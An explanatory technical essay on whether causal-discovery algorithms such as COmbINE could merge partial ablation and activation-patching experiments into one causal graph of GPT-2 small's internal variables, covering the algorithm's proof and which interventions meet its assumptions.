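# Combining partial ablation and patching experiments into one causal graph of a neural network's internal variables

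## The problem: many partial experiments on one network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change some of the quantities a trained network computes and record how others change. Each experiment covers only a few of these quantities, and different experiments cover different ones. Biologists face a similar difficulty with partial experiments on cells. Researchers in causal discovery, a field between statistics and computer science, have developed algorithms that merge such experiments into a single diagram of what causes what. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery from Multiple Interventions over Overlapping Variable Sets* (Triantafillou and Tsamardinos, 2015) presents one of these algorithms, COmbINE. The question is whether an algorithm of this kind could recover a consistent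 causal map of a network's internals.

### What there is to measure

Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to ___", a language model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this. The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this type.

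The model splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each. Twelve layers, one after another, read these lists and add to the numbers in them. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from one token's list to another's, and a block of neurons, which transforms each list separately. An internal variable is any quantity in this computation that a researcher can record or change.

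The output of an attention head is one such variable. Wang and colleagues found several heads in the late layers that copy the remaining name, here "Mary", to the output, and called them name mover heads. A single neuron is another, but neurons are hard to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives this as the reason many researchers have turned to features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. To find features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. On the Mary prompt, one might hope to find a feature that is active when a name has occurred twice.

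### Ablation and patching

To learn what a variable does, researchers overwrite it while the network runs. For example, they might overwrite the output of a name mover head at the end of the Mary sentence.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the head's average output, which would make zero an unusual value. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed the identity of the name but kept the fact that the head was outputting a name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the general rule that mean ablation deletes whatever varies across the chosen sentences and preserves whatever is constant. Resample ablation uses the output from another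 sentence, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store; Charlie gave a drink to", and is usually repeated over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns against confusing this with mean ablation, which inserts an average activation rather than averaging the effects of many different insertions.

Activation patching is the same operation, but the researcher chooses the second sentence for a purpose. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a destination prompt while overwriting one variable with its saved value, checks how the output changes, and repeats this for the next variable. The choice of source determines what the experiment can find. If the source is "Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to", both names stay where they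 were and only the correct answer changes, so the patch identifies variables that carry information about who receives the drink. A source with Alice and Bob in place of Mary and John identifies variables that represent the names themselves.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y where X directly influences Y. We can use three of the heads that Wang and colleagues describe as an example, pretending that each outputs a single number. D is a duplicate-token head, which signals that "John" has occurred twice. I is an inhibition head, which steers later heads away from "John". N is a name mover head. According to Wang and colleagues, the influence runs D → I → N.

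Over many sentences, D and N will tend to rise and fall together, but among sentences where I has the same value, knowing D does not help predict N. Statisticians then call D and N conditionally independent given I. With a finite sample, one has to test for this. The test returns a p-value, which is the probability of a dependence at least as strong as the one in the data if the two variables were independent. A small p-value is evidence of dependence. The PC algorithm, a standard method described in *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge whenever some test fails to reject independence at a chosen threshold. It therefore treats a failure to detect dependence as independence, which is risky in small samples.

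It is also risky because inferring "no arrow" from "independent" assumes faithfulness, which *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) defines as the condition that the independences among the variables are exactly those that the graph implies. Suppose D raised N by way of I and lowered it by the same amount through a direct arrow. The two effects would cancel, and D and N would look independent even though D influences N. This is less contrived than it sounds, because GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the correct name on this task. Trained networks also sometimes compensate for an ablated part, which can similarly hide an influence.

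Even with faithfulness, one conditional independence does not determine the graph. D and N are independent given I in the chain D → I → N, but also in the reversed chain N → I → D and in a graph where I causes both. Researchers can distinguish these graphs with a hard intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a hard intervention as replacing the rule that computes the variable with a constant. If setting I to various values changes N but not D, only D → I → N of the three graphs is consistent with the result.

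Latent variables, which do not appear in the data, may also influence the measured ones. If some earlier feature of the sentence affects both D and I, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Graphs mark a hidden common cause with a two-headed arrow, D ↔ I.

### Three experiments, five variables

Now add F, a feature from a sparse autoencoder, and L, the amount by which the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John". Imagine that three teams have published the following results. (The results are invented. "Set" means that the team replaced the variable with its value on an independently drawn sentence.)

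| Experiment | Variables measured | Variable set | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, I, N | none | All pairs dependent; D and N independent given I |
| 2 | I, N, L | I | All pairs dependent; I and L independent given N |
| 3 | D, F, L | F | L depends on D and on F; D and F independent |

The chain D → I → N → L with an extra arrow F → L fits all three experiments, but it is not the only graph that does. None of the experiments set D, so the link between D and I could be an arrow or a hidden common cause. None recorded F together with N, so F might act on L directly or through N.

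But F cannot do both. If F acted on N and, by a separate route, on L, it would be a hidden common cause of N and L in Experiment 2. I and F would then both be causes of N, so comparing only cases with the same N would make I and F dependent, and through F, I and L. The team found no dependence between I and L in such cases. Experiment 2 therefore narrows down what F can do, even though the team never recorded F, assuming faithfulness and that all three teams were studying the same mechanism. A person reading the three papers could easily miss this.

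COmbINE automates such reasoning and summarizes what all the fitting graphs share and where they differ. The summary is less informative when many graphs fit. Dhir and Lee (2019), in *Integrating overlapping datasets using bivariate causal discovery*, warn that the number of fitting graphs can be quite large for methods that rely on conditional independence.

### Why not record everything at once?

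An obvious objection is that researchers don't need to piece together a neural network's causal graph from partial experiments. The biologists for whom Triantafillou and Tsamardinos built their example had to work with partial data because their mass cytometer could measure only about 30 variables in a run. In contrast, one run of a neural network computes every activation, and a researcher can save them all. Geiger and colleagues also grant that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a deep learning model. They add that researchers can measure and manipulate its smallest variables with perfect precision, unlike those of weather, brains or economies.

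The objection is right about the wiring. Each head in GPT-2 small can read what every earlier layer wrote, so anyone who knows the architecture can list the 9,504 pairs of heads in which the earlier one can influence the later one. An algorithm that rediscovered this list would be useless. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, makes a similar point about neurons: intervening on them one at a time reveals links to all downstream neurons, which merely reproduces the architecture. The wiring is still useful as prior knowledge, because influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. In the example above, this rules out an arrow from I back to D.

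The wiring is the same for every sentence, so it doesn't show which of the 9,504 connections matter for "Mary". The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. The unknown graph connects features or other meaningful variables for a given kind of input, with arrows only where the influence is large enough to matter. The weights of the network and the autoencoder determine this graph too. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats features as nodes in the model's own computation, alongside an error term for whatever the autoencoder misses. The graph is unknown because working it out takes a lot of computation.

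One reason to accept partial data is that the feature dictionaries are large. Marks and colleagues used autoencoders with 64 times as many features as activation dimensions for one small model, and 8 times as many for a larger one. Even the lower ratio would give GPT-2 small 6,144 features at each site, or about 74,000 with one site per layer. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Marks and colleagues therefore used a gradient approximation that estimates the effects of all features at once.

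This shows that intervening on every feature is impractical, but a researcher can still record every feature, since a single run yields all their values. The limit on interventions also gives little reason to use COmbINE. The COmbINE paper reports that the method scales to about 100 variables when the graph is sparse, so a researcher would first have to pick a shortlist of features, and could then record all of them in every experiment.

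Another reply is that separate studies examine different parts of a network. Wang and colleagues intervened on attention heads but not on the neuron blocks. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied the same task in the same model using sparse features. One graph covering both would be useful, but GPT-2 small is public, and rerunning both analyses with joint recordings would be easier than merging their results. This reply therefore matters mainly when a rerun is impossible or very expensive. Merging is also difficult because COmbINE assumes that a single mechanism produced all its data, and the two studies very likely posed or scored the task differently. The newer one reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues.

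Experiments on single components can miss effects that appear only under joint interventions, but there are too many combinations to test them all. Heimersheim and Nanda consider two components, either of which is enough to produce the right output, so that only corrupting both shows that they matter. Wang and colleagues found real cases of this kind, in which backup heads take over copying the name when the usual heads are knocked out. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is a manageable number of experiments, but nearly half a million triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. With 74,000 features, there are 2.7 billion pairs alone. Bleher estimates that N neurons have on the order of 3ᴺ candidate links between two separate groups of neurons, and tests the idea on networks with about a dozen neurons.

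So the interventions will always be partial, even if the recordings are complete. This is a reason to merge experiments, but a narrower one than the table suggests. The merger would have to reconcile different interventions on much the same variables, but it could often avoid the harder task of linking variables that nobody recorded together. A merged graph can predict the result of an untried joint ablation only if its assumptions hold. They can fail when two heads back each other up, because ablating either head alone suggests that it has no arrow to the output. An algorithm that relies on those results will leave out both arrows.

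### What researchers have tried

Repeated searches of arXiv and the wider web found no published use of COmbINE, or of any similar merging algorithm, on the internals of a neural network. The searches did not cover citation indexes, so an obscure attempt may exist. Any judgment about how well COmbINE would work on a network is therefore an inference from its proofs, its results on other data, and the results of ablation experiments on networks.

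Several projects come close to combining partial experiments into one causal graph. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use sparse regression to learn a graph over heads, neurons or features from one set of recordings, without interventions. They call the branch of causal discovery they draw on "largely unexplored" in this area. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) learns a graph over sparse features with the DAGMA algorithm. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a certain causal discovery algorithm identifies a simplified, higher-level causal model of a detailed system. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, combine hypotheses rather than experiments. They take several simple accounts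 of how GPT-2 small adds three numbers and let different accounts apply to different inputs.

Constraint-based discovery, which includes COmbINE, has progressed even less. The software project Mechanistic Validity has an undated documentation page titled *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*. The page describes a script that would run the PC algorithm on attention heads and neuron blocks, with the Mary-and-John task as its example, but lists the script as a stub that has not yet been implemented.

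## The proof: how COmbINE merges experiments

Algorithms that merge data sets learn a separate graph from each one and then look for a single causal model that fits them all (Yu, Li and Liu, 2016, *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery*). Early examples are ION, from 2008, and IOD, from 2011. Both assume that nobody intervened in any of the data sets and that the true graph has no cycles (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo, *Constraint-based Causal Discovery*). A 2010 method by Triantafillou, Tsamardinos and Tollis makes the same assumptions. It turns the findings into logical statements and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make all the statements true or shows that none exist.

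*Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Hoyer and colleagues, 2013) extended the SAT approach to interventions and to graphs with cycles. Its method returns nothing if two findings contradict each other, and Triantafillou and Tsamardinos report that it can handle only about 12 variables. COmbINE can handle larger graphs and contradictory findings, but it does not allow cycles. This restriction matters little here, because within one run of a language model influence flows only from earlier layers to later ones.

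### Why COmbINE needs two kinds of graph

COmbINE represents the unknown mechanism as a semi-Markov causal model, an acyclic graph with arrows for direct influence and two-headed arrows for hidden common causes. A pair of variables can have both kinds of edge. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables are in the graph, so if we left I out of the chain D → I → N, the graph would have an arrow D → N.

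In a hard intervention, researchers set I from outside. To show this in the graph, we erase every edge with an arrowhead at I, including two-headed arrows, and leave everything else alone.

It is harder to tell from the graph which variables will be independent. Dependence travels along paths, and conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path usually blocks it, as conditioning on I blocks D → I → N. The exception is a collider, a variable with arrowheads pointing at it from both sides of the path, like N in I → N ← F. It blocks the path by default, and conditioning on it or on something it influences opens the path.

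An inducing path between two variables keeps them dependent whichever measured variables we condition on. The formal definition requires every non-collider between the ends of the path to be latent, so that we can't condition on it, and every collider to influence at least one of the ends, directly or indirectly. A single edge meets both requirements because there are no variables between its ends.

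The requirement on colliders is less obvious than the one on latent variables. Suppose that, besides the chain D → I → N, some unrecorded feature influences both I and N, so that the graph contains I ↔ N. If we do not condition on I, D and N are dependent through the chain. Conditioning on I blocks the chain but opens the path D → I ↔ N, on which I is a collider. D and N are therefore dependent either way, even though D has no direct influence on N.

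COmbINE runs the FCI algorithm on each data set. FCI uses a kind of ancestral graph in which two variables have an edge whenever they stay dependent no matter which measured variables we condition on. The arrow D → N means only that D causes N, perhaps indirectly. In the example with the unrecorded feature, the ancestral graph has the arrows D → I, I → N and D → N. It would have the same three arrows if D also influenced N directly.

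But setting I makes D and N independent if D acts on N only through I, and leaves them dependent if D also acts on N directly. The same experiment can therefore have two different outcomes for one ancestral graph, so we cannot predict the effect of an intervention by erasing edges from the graph. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2025), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions*, use this example, with other letters, to show the advantage of hard interventions. A soft intervention, which changes how I responds to its causes without cutting it off from them, leaves D and N dependent in both cases.

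Triantafillou and Tsamardinos give a similar example with four variables, in which setting C removes the edge between A and D from the ancestral graph, even though the experiment sets neither A nor D. COmbINE therefore uses ancestral graphs only to summarise single experiments. It searches for a semi-Markov causal model that can explain all the summaries at once.

### From recordings to one summary graph

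We can follow the algorithm through the three invented experiments in the earlier table, where the second team set I and the third team set F.

COmbINE first runs FCI on each data set. Like the PC algorithm, FCI removes the edge between two variables if any test finds them independent. It then works out as many arrowheads as the independences allow. The result is a partial ancestral graph, which summarises all the ancestral graphs that fit that data set. A small circle marks any end of an edge that could be either an arrowhead or a tail.

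Experiment 1 gives D ∘–∘ I ∘–∘ N. The influence could run in either direction or start from I, but I cannot be a collider, because conditioning on it made D and N independent. Experiment 3 gives D ∘→ L ←∘ F. L must be a collider because D and F were independent to begin with.

COmbINE next builds a starting graph that contains every edge the data have not yet ruled out. It includes any edge that appears in at least one of the partial ancestral graphs, and it adds edges that could exist without having shown up. F and I get an edge because no experiment recorded both. Experiment 2 recorded both I and L and found no link, but the team had set I, which would have hidden an arrow from L to I or a common cause of the two. An arrow from I to L would have shown up, so COmbINE adds an edge between them with an arrowhead at I.

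In this example, the starting graph keeps nine of the ten possible edges. It omits the edge between D and N because Experiment 1 recorded both variables without setting either, and they were independent given I. The graph therefore shows very little about the causal structure. Its purpose is to limit the number of paths the algorithm has to consider.

COmbINE then translates each finding into a statement about paths in the unknown graph. Write Pᵢ for the partial ancestral graph from experiment i. For each pair of variables that the experiment recorded, the formula includes

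adjacent(X, Y, Pᵢ) ↔ some path between X and Y is inducing in experiment i.

X and Y have an edge in Pᵢ if and only if at least one of the possible paths between them is inducing. For example, Experiment 3 found an edge between D and L. That team did not record I or N, so the chain D → I → N → L would count as an inducing path and explain the edge. A direct arrow from D to L would also explain it, and the formula allows both possibilities.

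Other statements constrain the directions of edges. Since I is not a collider in Experiment 1, it must influence D or N. Since L is a collider in Experiment 3, it must influence neither D nor F in that experiment's graph. General statements rule out cycles and edges with tails at both ends.

FCI ignores the fact that researchers set some of the variables. This information enters the formula through the definition of an inducing path, because no path can explain a finding if it uses an arrowhead that the intervention erased. In Experiment 2 the team set I and still found that I and N were dependent. A direct edge between I and N can explain this only if it has a tail at I:

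inducing(I–N, Experiment 2) ↔ I and N have an edge, and the edge leaves I.

An arrow from N to I, or a hidden common cause of the two, would not be enough. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos compare such an intervention to a randomised controlled trial. The value researchers impose must vary from case to case, or no test could find a dependence between it and anything else.

Together, these statements form one long formula. Its unknowns are whether each pair of variables has an edge and which marks are at the edge's ends, so each solution is a graph that fits all the experiments. COmbINE summarizes the solutions without listing them. For each edge, it uses the SAT solver to check whether the formula has a solution with the edge and whether it has one without it. COmbINE draws a solid edge if every solution contains it, draws a dashed edge if only some do, and omits the edge if none do. It treats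 arrowheads and tails in the same way.

Hyttinen and colleagues, whose method ends with the same step, point out that the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of unknowns. But each check can be slow. With real data, wrong test results can also leave the formula with no solution, in which case COmbINE discards the findings with the lowest confidence.

### An edge between variables that nobody recorded together

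Triantafillou and Tsamardinos show what merging can achieve with an example of four variables and two experiments, neither involving an intervention. The first experiment measures X, Y and W. All three are dependent, but X and W are independent given Y. The second measures X, Z and W, and the same pattern holds with Z in place of Y.

If these were studies of a language model, one team would report that head Y accounts for all of X's influence on W, and the other that head Z does. If COmbINE's assumptions hold, the two reports are compatible, but Y and Z are not parallel routes from X to W. If they were, conditioning on one head would leave the other route open, which would contradict both reports.

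We can find the graphs that fit by going through the possible edges. X and W cannot have an edge between them, because then they would never be independent.

X–Y and Y–W cannot both be edges. The first experiment showed that Y is not a collider between X and W, so the path X–Y–W would make X and W dependent unless someone conditioned on Y. The second team did not record Y, so they could not condition on it, and X and W would have stayed dependent in that experiment whatever the value of Z. By the same reasoning, X–Z and Z–W cannot both be edges.

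But the first experiment also found that X and Y are dependent no matter which measured variables we condition on. If there is no edge between them, this dependence must run through Z, which requires the edges X–Z and Z–Y. Likewise, if there is no edge between Y and W, their dependence requires the edges Y–Z and Z–W.

At least one of X–Y and Y–W is missing. If Y–W is missing, then Y–Z and Z–W are edges and X–Z is not, so X–Y must be an edge. This gives the chain X–Y–Z–W. If X–Y is missing instead, the same steps give X–Z–Y–W. X–Y and Y–W cannot both be missing, because that would require both X–Z and Z–W to be edges.

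Y and Z are neighbours in both chains, so COmbINE draws a solid edge between them, even though no experiment recorded them together. It draws no edge between X and W, and dashed edges between the other four pairs. None of the directions are certain. If the first team had set X and still found X and Y dependent, influence would have to run from X towards W in both chains, although Y could still come before or after Z.

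In a neural network, a researcher could record Y and Z on the same inputs and check the inferred edge within minutes, so neural networks are a good place to test whether COmbINE's inferences are correct.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Triantafillou and Tsamardinos prove that, under their assumptions, a graph satisfies the formula if and only if it fits all the experiments. A graph fits an experiment if, after we remove the edges into the variables that the researchers set, it implies exactly the independences that hold in that experiment's data.

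It follows that COmbINE is sound and complete. It is sound because every solid edge, absent edge, and solid arrowhead or tail in its summary is correct for all the fitting graphs. It is complete because any edge, absence of an edge, arrowhead or tail shared by all the fitting graphs appears as such in the summary. The true graph is one of the fitting graphs, so the solid parts of the summary are true of it.

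The theorem requires all of the following:

- A single mechanism, which a semi-Markov causal model can describe, produced all the data. The experiments differ only in which variables the researchers recorded and which they set.
- The researchers know which variables they set, and they recorded those variables.
- The interventions are hard.
- The interventions are local. Setting a variable affects others only by way of that variable, and every other variable responds to its causes as before.
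- There is no selection, meaning that whether a case enters the data does not depend on the variables under study.
- Faithfulness holds in the original graph and in the altered graph of every experiment.
- Every independence test gives the right answer, and the algorithm can condition on any number of variables and consider paths of any length.

The selection assumption may be the least familiar. Suppose that D and F are independent and that each helps the model choose "Mary". If a researcher keeps only the sentences the model completed correctly, those with a weak signal from D will tend to have a strong one from F, so D and F will look dependent. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) describes both selection and hidden common causes as sources of spurious dependences that can make parts of a graph impossible to recover.

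No test is perfect, and the errors can do more harm than one might expect. Hahn, Zajak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding*, give an example in which several sites each hold part of the data. IOD combined the sites' p-values, but the tests were too weak to detect some real dependences, and no graph fitted the results. When Hahn and colleagues instead fitted a joint statistical model across the sites, without moving the data, the algorithm recovered the correct graph. A network researcher is in a better position because they can usually run the network on more inputs with little effort, but larger samples do not help with the other assumptions.

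Users will also rarely meet the condition about paths of any length, because searching for all possible inducing paths takes the most computation of any part of the algorithm. In their simulations, Triantafillou and Tsamardinos by default considered only paths up to length three and conditioned on at most five variables. The limit on path length could be a problem in a network with many layers, where the real route between two recorded variables may pass through too many unrecorded variables to fit within the limit. The solver then has to explain the dependence by a shorter path, which may require an edge that does not exist.

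COmbINE is also complete only in the sense that it makes full use of the independences within each data set. Comparisons between data sets can reveal more. Suppose that one team records X and Y without intervening, another team sets X, and both find that X and Y are dependent. X must then influence Y. Independence tests cannot show whether X and Y also share a hidden cause, because they will be dependent in both data sets either way.

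The average value of Y could settle it. If that average differs between sentences where X happens to be high and sentences where someone has set X to the same high value, X and Y must share a hidden cause. Zhou and colleagues call this comparison a do-see test. They present an algorithm that uses both do-see tests and independences to merge hard-intervention experiments, and they prove that it is sound.

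Activation patching compares a patched run with an unpatched one. COmbINE ignores this comparison, which is what most patching studies report. Zhou and colleagues consider experiments that all cover the same variables. This is often realistic for a network, so their approach may be a better starting point than COmbINE.

### How many graphs can fit

In the example with X, Y, Z and W, two small data sets still leave 14 possible graphs, and more if we allow a pair to have both an arrow and a hidden common cause. Each of the two chains can have seven sets of directions, because the influence can start from any of the four variables and spread outwards, or from a hidden common cause of any of the three neighbouring pairs.

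*Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (Bang and Didelez, 2025) gives another example with four variables. One data set covers A, B and C, and the other covers B, C and D. IOD checks 73 candidate graphs and returns eight partial ancestral graphs, each representing a class of causal graphs. According to the paper, the output would be very large if the data sets shared no variables.

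The number of candidate graphs grows quickly with the number of variables. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs. Even if we know the order in which the variables can influence each other, each pair could have no edge, an arrow, a two-headed arrow or both, which gives 4¹⁹⁰ graphs, or more than 10¹¹⁴. The data will rule out nearly all of them, but there may still be far too many left to list. Hyttinen and colleagues describe the output of ION as often unmanageable, even for a computer.

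Some researchers still aim to list every consistent graph. Suzuki, Kanamori and colleagues (2026) do so in *I-CAM-UV*, but they assume that the data follow a causal additive model, which restricts how causes combine. Dhir and Lee reduce the number of graphs with tests that can distinguish cause from effect in a single pair of variables, even where independences cannot. According to Bang and Didelez, this method requires that there be no hidden common causes.

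COmbINE avoids the problem by reporting on each edge separately, but this loses information. The summary for X, Y, Z and W has four dashed edges, which on their own would allow 16 combinations, but only two of these are possible. Hyttinen and colleagues give a simpler case, in which researchers passively observe a system whose true graph is x → y → z. An edge-by-edge summary marks the edges between neighbours as unknown, because x ← y ← z fits the data equally well. The summary does not show that the data exclude x → y ← z.

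The formula still contains this information. Hyttinen and colleagues explain that one can define a new unknown for any claim about the graph and have the solver check whether the claim holds in every solution. An interpretability researcher could, for example, check whether every route from D to L passes through N. Researchers often care more about a claim like this than about the status of any one edge, and the answer can be certain even when most edges are dashed.

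### Adding the order of the layers

The algorithm as described does not use our knowledge of which parts of a network come first. Bang and Didelez study how to use such knowledge in cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. What happens to a person at 60 cannot affect what happened to them at 10, so one can sort the variables into tiers by time and forbid arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. Bang and Didelez add this rule to IOD and call the result tIOD.

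A network's layers are tiers in the same sense. GPT-2 small would have 24 tiers, two per layer, because the attention heads in a layer come before its block of neurons. Bang and Didelez also treat measurements from different stages of life as separate variables, such as physical activity in childhood and in adolescence. Likewise, a feature in layer 5 and a similar one in layer 8 would be separate variables, even if a researcher gave them the same label.

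Their method relies on a fact about graphs. If conditioning on some set of variables makes A and B independent, then so does conditioning on some set with no variables from tiers later than both A and B. An algorithm can therefore ignore N and L, which come later, when it tests whether D and I have an edge. This leads to fewer tests and, as Bang and Didelez expect from earlier results on a simpler algorithm, fewer errors.

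The order can also reduce the number of graphs. In the example with 73 candidates, Bang and Didelez put A, B and C in the first tier and D in the second. The number of candidates falls to 18, but the output is still the same eight partial ancestral graphs. In a second example, they keep the same true graph, but one data set covers A, B and D and the other covers A, C and D. Some of the graphs that IOD returns in this case require D to influence B or C. This contradicts the order, so tIOD returns fewer graphs.

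All of this is for data without interventions, but the fact about conditioning also applies to ablation and patching experiments. It holds for any acyclic graph that respects the tiers, and setting a variable only removes edges, so the altered graph still respects them. COmbINE could therefore skip the same tests when it runs FCI on data from an intervention.

The ban on backward arrows carries over as well. Hyttinen and colleagues show that one can add such background knowledge to a SAT formula as extra statements, and COmbINE's formula has an unknown for each arrowhead and tail. The solutions would then be the graphs that fit all the experiments and respect the order of the layers. This is a short inference from the two sets of results, since the ban only adds a condition to a formula whose solutions we already understand.

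The SAT approach has an advantage over tIOD. In its full version, tIOD adds the arrowheads that the order implies and then applies rules to derive others. Bang and Didelez prove that this is sound, but nobody knows whether the rules are enough to derive every consequence. A SAT solver doesn't need these rules, because it checks each edge and each mark directly. The savings that Bang and Didelez report, such as the drop from 73 candidates to 18, do not apply to COmbINE, because it does not go through candidate graphs one at a time.

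Suppose we also know that X, Y, Z and W are in successive layers of a network. The chain X–Z–Y–W is then impossible because Z is not a collider, so it would have to influence X or Y, which are both in earlier layers. This leaves X–Y–Z–W, with the directions Y → Z and Z → W. All three edges become solid, and only two of the 14 graphs remain, one in which X influences Y and one in which they share a hidden cause.

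Setting X in an experiment could distinguish these two graphs. In a network, the order of the layers determines which way an arrow can point, so interventions mainly help distinguish influence from a hidden common cause. Some hidden causes will still go undetected. In the three experiments with D, I, N, F and L, the order rules out an arrow from L back to I, but I and L might still share a hidden cause, because only Experiment 2 recorded both, and that team had set I. A single data set that recorded all the variables with no intervention would help resolve many such cases, and it is the easiest kind to collect from a network.

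The order of the layers can also reveal that an assumption has failed. Suppose that Y and Z are heads in the same layer, with X before them and W after them. Heads in the same layer cannot influence each other, and neither can influence X, so no graph fits the two experiments and the formula has no solution. A real network could still produce these findings if Y and Z compute nearly the same thing from X and other inputs. Conditioning on either head is then almost as good as conditioning on both, so each team will find that its own head accounts for X's whole influence on W. This violates faithfulness. Without the order of the layers, COmbINE would draw a solid edge between Y and Z and would not show that faithfulness had failed.

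## Which ablations and patches meet the proof's assumptions

COmbINE's proof applies to experiments that set a whole variable from outside and disturb nothing else directly. Only some ablations and patches do this. The proof also assumes faithfulness and no selection, and whether these assumptions hold depends mainly on which variables researchers record and which prompts they keep.

### Zero and mean ablation

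Zero ablation is a hard intervention because it cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Mean ablation is also a hard intervention if the researcher uses one average for all sentences.

COmbINE tests for independence within one data set at a time, so a variable that is zero in every run will appear independent of all the others. In the three invented experiments, the second team patched I with varying values and found that N and L depended on it. If the team had zeroed I instead, COmbINE would have treated the lack of dependence as evidence that I influences neither N nor L.

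This can reverse an arrow. Experiment 1 showed that I influences D or N. If the ablation rules out N, I must influence D, and the merged graph will contain I → D instead of D → I. That arrow is impossible given the order of the layers, so a researcher who had added the order to the formula would find that no graph fits.

One solution is to skip every test that involves I and delete I from the graph for that experiment, since other variables cannot depend on each other through a constant. This would change COmbINE, but it follows from the definition of a hard intervention. The ablated data would still be useful because D, N and L still vary. For example, if D and N are independent when I is zero, D has no direct influence on N.

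### Randomised and matched patches

A randomised patch replaces I with its value on a sentence drawn independently of the one the model is processing. The imposed value varies from run to run and nothing upstream of I affects it, so the patch meets the proof's requirements for setting a variable. Resample ablation also meets them if the researcher records the imposed value and outcome of every run, not just an average over runs.

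A researcher who sets two variables in the same run should take their values from different source sentences. If I and F take their values from the same sentence, they will tend to be correlated. COmbINE erases every arrow into either variable, so no path in the graph could explain this correlation.

Many patching studies instead match the source to the original sentence. For example, if the source changes only who gives the drink, the imposed value still carries information about the names. Suppose an early feature E tracks the first name in the sentence. If a researcher patches N this way across many sentences, N will vary with E, because the source and the original always have the same first name. COmbINE has erased the arrows into N, so its graph can represent this dependence only if N influences E, which is impossible because E comes earlier in the network.

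The mistake is harder to notice with a later variable. If some names are easier for the model than others, the names will affect L directly as well as through the patched value of N. Some of the dependence between N and L will then come from the names but look like an effect of N.

Causal scrubbing, a method for checking a proposed circuit, deliberately uses matched sources. Geiger and colleagues describe it as replacing each connection inside the circuit with its value on a random input that agrees with the original on the relevant high-level variable. For example, if the circuit supposedly passes on the position of the repeated name, the source must have the repeated name in the same position. This is a sensible way to test a hypothesis, but it makes the imposed values depend on the original input.

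To avoid this problem, an experimenter can fix the template and choose the names in the source and the original independently. The shared words are then the same in every run, so they cannot create dependence. However, a randomised patch changes several things about the sentence at once, so it can show that I influences N, but not whether I carries the names, their positions or something else.

### Path patching

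Path patching changes a single connection. To test whether head I influences head N directly, a researcher runs the model on a source sentence and saves the value of I. They then run it on the original sentence with I set to the saved value and the other heads frozen at their original values, and record N's new value. Finally, they run the original sentence again with N set to that value and let everything after N recompute.

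In the last run, N depends on the source through I and on the original sentence through its other inputs. This is a soft intervention on N, because N still responds to most of its usual causes. Every other head that reads I receives its original value.

COmbINE cannot represent this because its formula records only which variables researchers set. Listing N as set would remove the arrows into N from causes that still affect it. Listing I would imply that the change in I reached every head that reads I.

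Excluding path patching leaves out a lot of evidence, because it is one of the main techniques in circuit research. Wang and colleagues used it on the Mary-and-John task, for example. A researcher could still add the results by hand. If changing I changes N while everything else stays frozen, the graph has an arrow I → N, and the researcher can require that arrow in the formula as background knowledge, just like the order of the layers. Geiger and colleagues note that simpler versions of path patching freeze nothing. Those versions support only the weaker claim that I influences N by some route.

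### Editing one feature

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of feature directions, and Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write out what the common edits do to this sum. If feature j has direction fⱼ and strength zⱼ, then

- zero ablation subtracts zⱼfⱼ,
- mean ablation adds (r − zⱼ)fⱼ, where r is a fixed reference value,
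- steering adds a fixed multiple of fⱼ.

All three leave whatever the autoencoder misses unchanged. Both kinds of ablation set the strength to a constant, so they are hard interventions and have the drawback described above. Steering is a soft intervention because zⱼ still varies with its causes.

Feature edits can also violate the assumption that interventions are local. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, analyse a simplified case in which one measures each feature by projecting the activations onto its direction. Raising feature j by δ then changes the measured value of feature k by

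δ⟨fₖ, fⱼ⟩,

where ⟨fₖ, fⱼ⟩ is the overlap between the two directions, which is zero if they are perpendicular and one if they are identical.

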